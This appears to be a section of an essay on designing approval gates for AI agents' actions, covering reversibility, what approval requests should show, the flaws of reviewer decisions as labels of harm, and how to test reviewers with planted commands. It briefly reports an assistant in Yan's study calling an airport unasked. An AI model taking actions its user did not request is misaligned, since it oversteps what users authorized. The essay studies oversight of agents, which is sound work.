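An operator can avoid some approval requests by making actions reversible. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback, so that developers can undo unwanted effects and don't have to catch every problem in advance. If the software saved a copy of the 14 branches before deleting them, a mistake would take a few minutes to fix, and the gate could probably allow the deletion without human approval.

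### What each request should show

A request to approve the branch deletion could read as follows. The details are invented.

> You asked the agent to "clean up old branches". It proposes to delete 14 branches from the team's server. Three of them contain commits by other people that exist nowhere else (open the list). It is unlikely (10% to 20%) that someone would lose work they still need. Redoing that work would cost about $4,000. There is no backup, so nobody can undo the deletion. The gate could not determine whether you meant the server or only your own machine.

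The next table separates the parts that researchers have tested on approvals of agents' actions from those that rest on other evidence.

| Part of the request | Tested on agent approvals? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action and its target | Yes | Unsafe approvals were 43.3% with exact inputs and 55.0% without |
| The user's own words | Yes, but only together with the event log | Unsafe approvals were 32.5% with both |
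| How the harm would happen, with links to the evidence | Yes, but the gain over a plain log is uncertain | Unsafe approvals were 24.2% |
| A defined event, with a word and a numeric range | No | Inferred from research on climate reports |
| The cost | No | Inferred from the expected-cost rule |
| Whether anyone can undo the action | No | Inferred from the value of rollback |
| What the gate doesn't know | Not separately | A design principle of the best-performing screen |

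The facts should come from records of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues built their screen this way, for much the same reason that auto mode's classifier ignores the agent's explanations. A second model can write the prose, as CORA's Diagnostician does, but every claim should link to something the reviewer can open.

It is less clear where to put the probability. A reviewer who reads "unlikely" first may not bother to open the list of branches. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to engage with the problem before deciding. A gate could similarly require the reviewer to confirm which branches belong to other people before it shows the probability. Nobody seems to have tested this on agents' actions. It would take extra time, so an operator should reserve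 it for the actions that could do the most damage.

### Using reviewers' decisions as labels

Setting a threshold requires labelled cases. Reviewers' approvals and refusals are convenient but unreliable labels, because people approve many harmful actions. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and that reviewers catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. They would refuse only one or two of the ten. If the operator treated every approved action as harmless, the recorded rate of harm would be about 0.14% instead of 1%, and a gate calibrated on those records would underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

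Refusals are also unreliable as labels of harm. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 14.2% of harmless requests and 75.8% of unsafe ones. At those rates, reviewers of the same 1,000 actions would refuse about 140 harmless ones and 8 harmful ones, so about 95% of the refused actions would be harmless.

Reviewers can also approve an action for reasons other than safety. In Yan's study, the assistant called the airport to confirm a flight, which the user had not asked for. Participants approved this in 98 of 109 prompts, and many people would be glad of such a call. A gate should therefore ask reviewers for a reason when they refuse, such as "I didn't ask for this", "this could do damage" or "I can't tell". Only the second is close to a label of harm. The first helps show what users have authorized, which is what auto mode most often got wrong in the misses that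 Anthropic examined.

An action's outcome is a better label than the reviewer's opinion. If someone restores a deleted branch a week later, the deletion probably did harm. Labelling actions by outcome requires records, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. Refused actions have no outcome, so the operator needs to try them in a copy of the system or get a careful second opinion. A random sample of allowed actions also needs a second review, because otherwise the records will contain only the harms that somebody happened to notice.

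An operator can measure how often reviewers catch dangerous commands by using Anthropic's method of occasionally showing them one that the software will never run. If reviewers catch 8 of 60, their true catch rate is probably between 7% and 24%. That range is narrow enough to show that, at the prices given earlier, the gate should stop sending them commands or change what it shows them.
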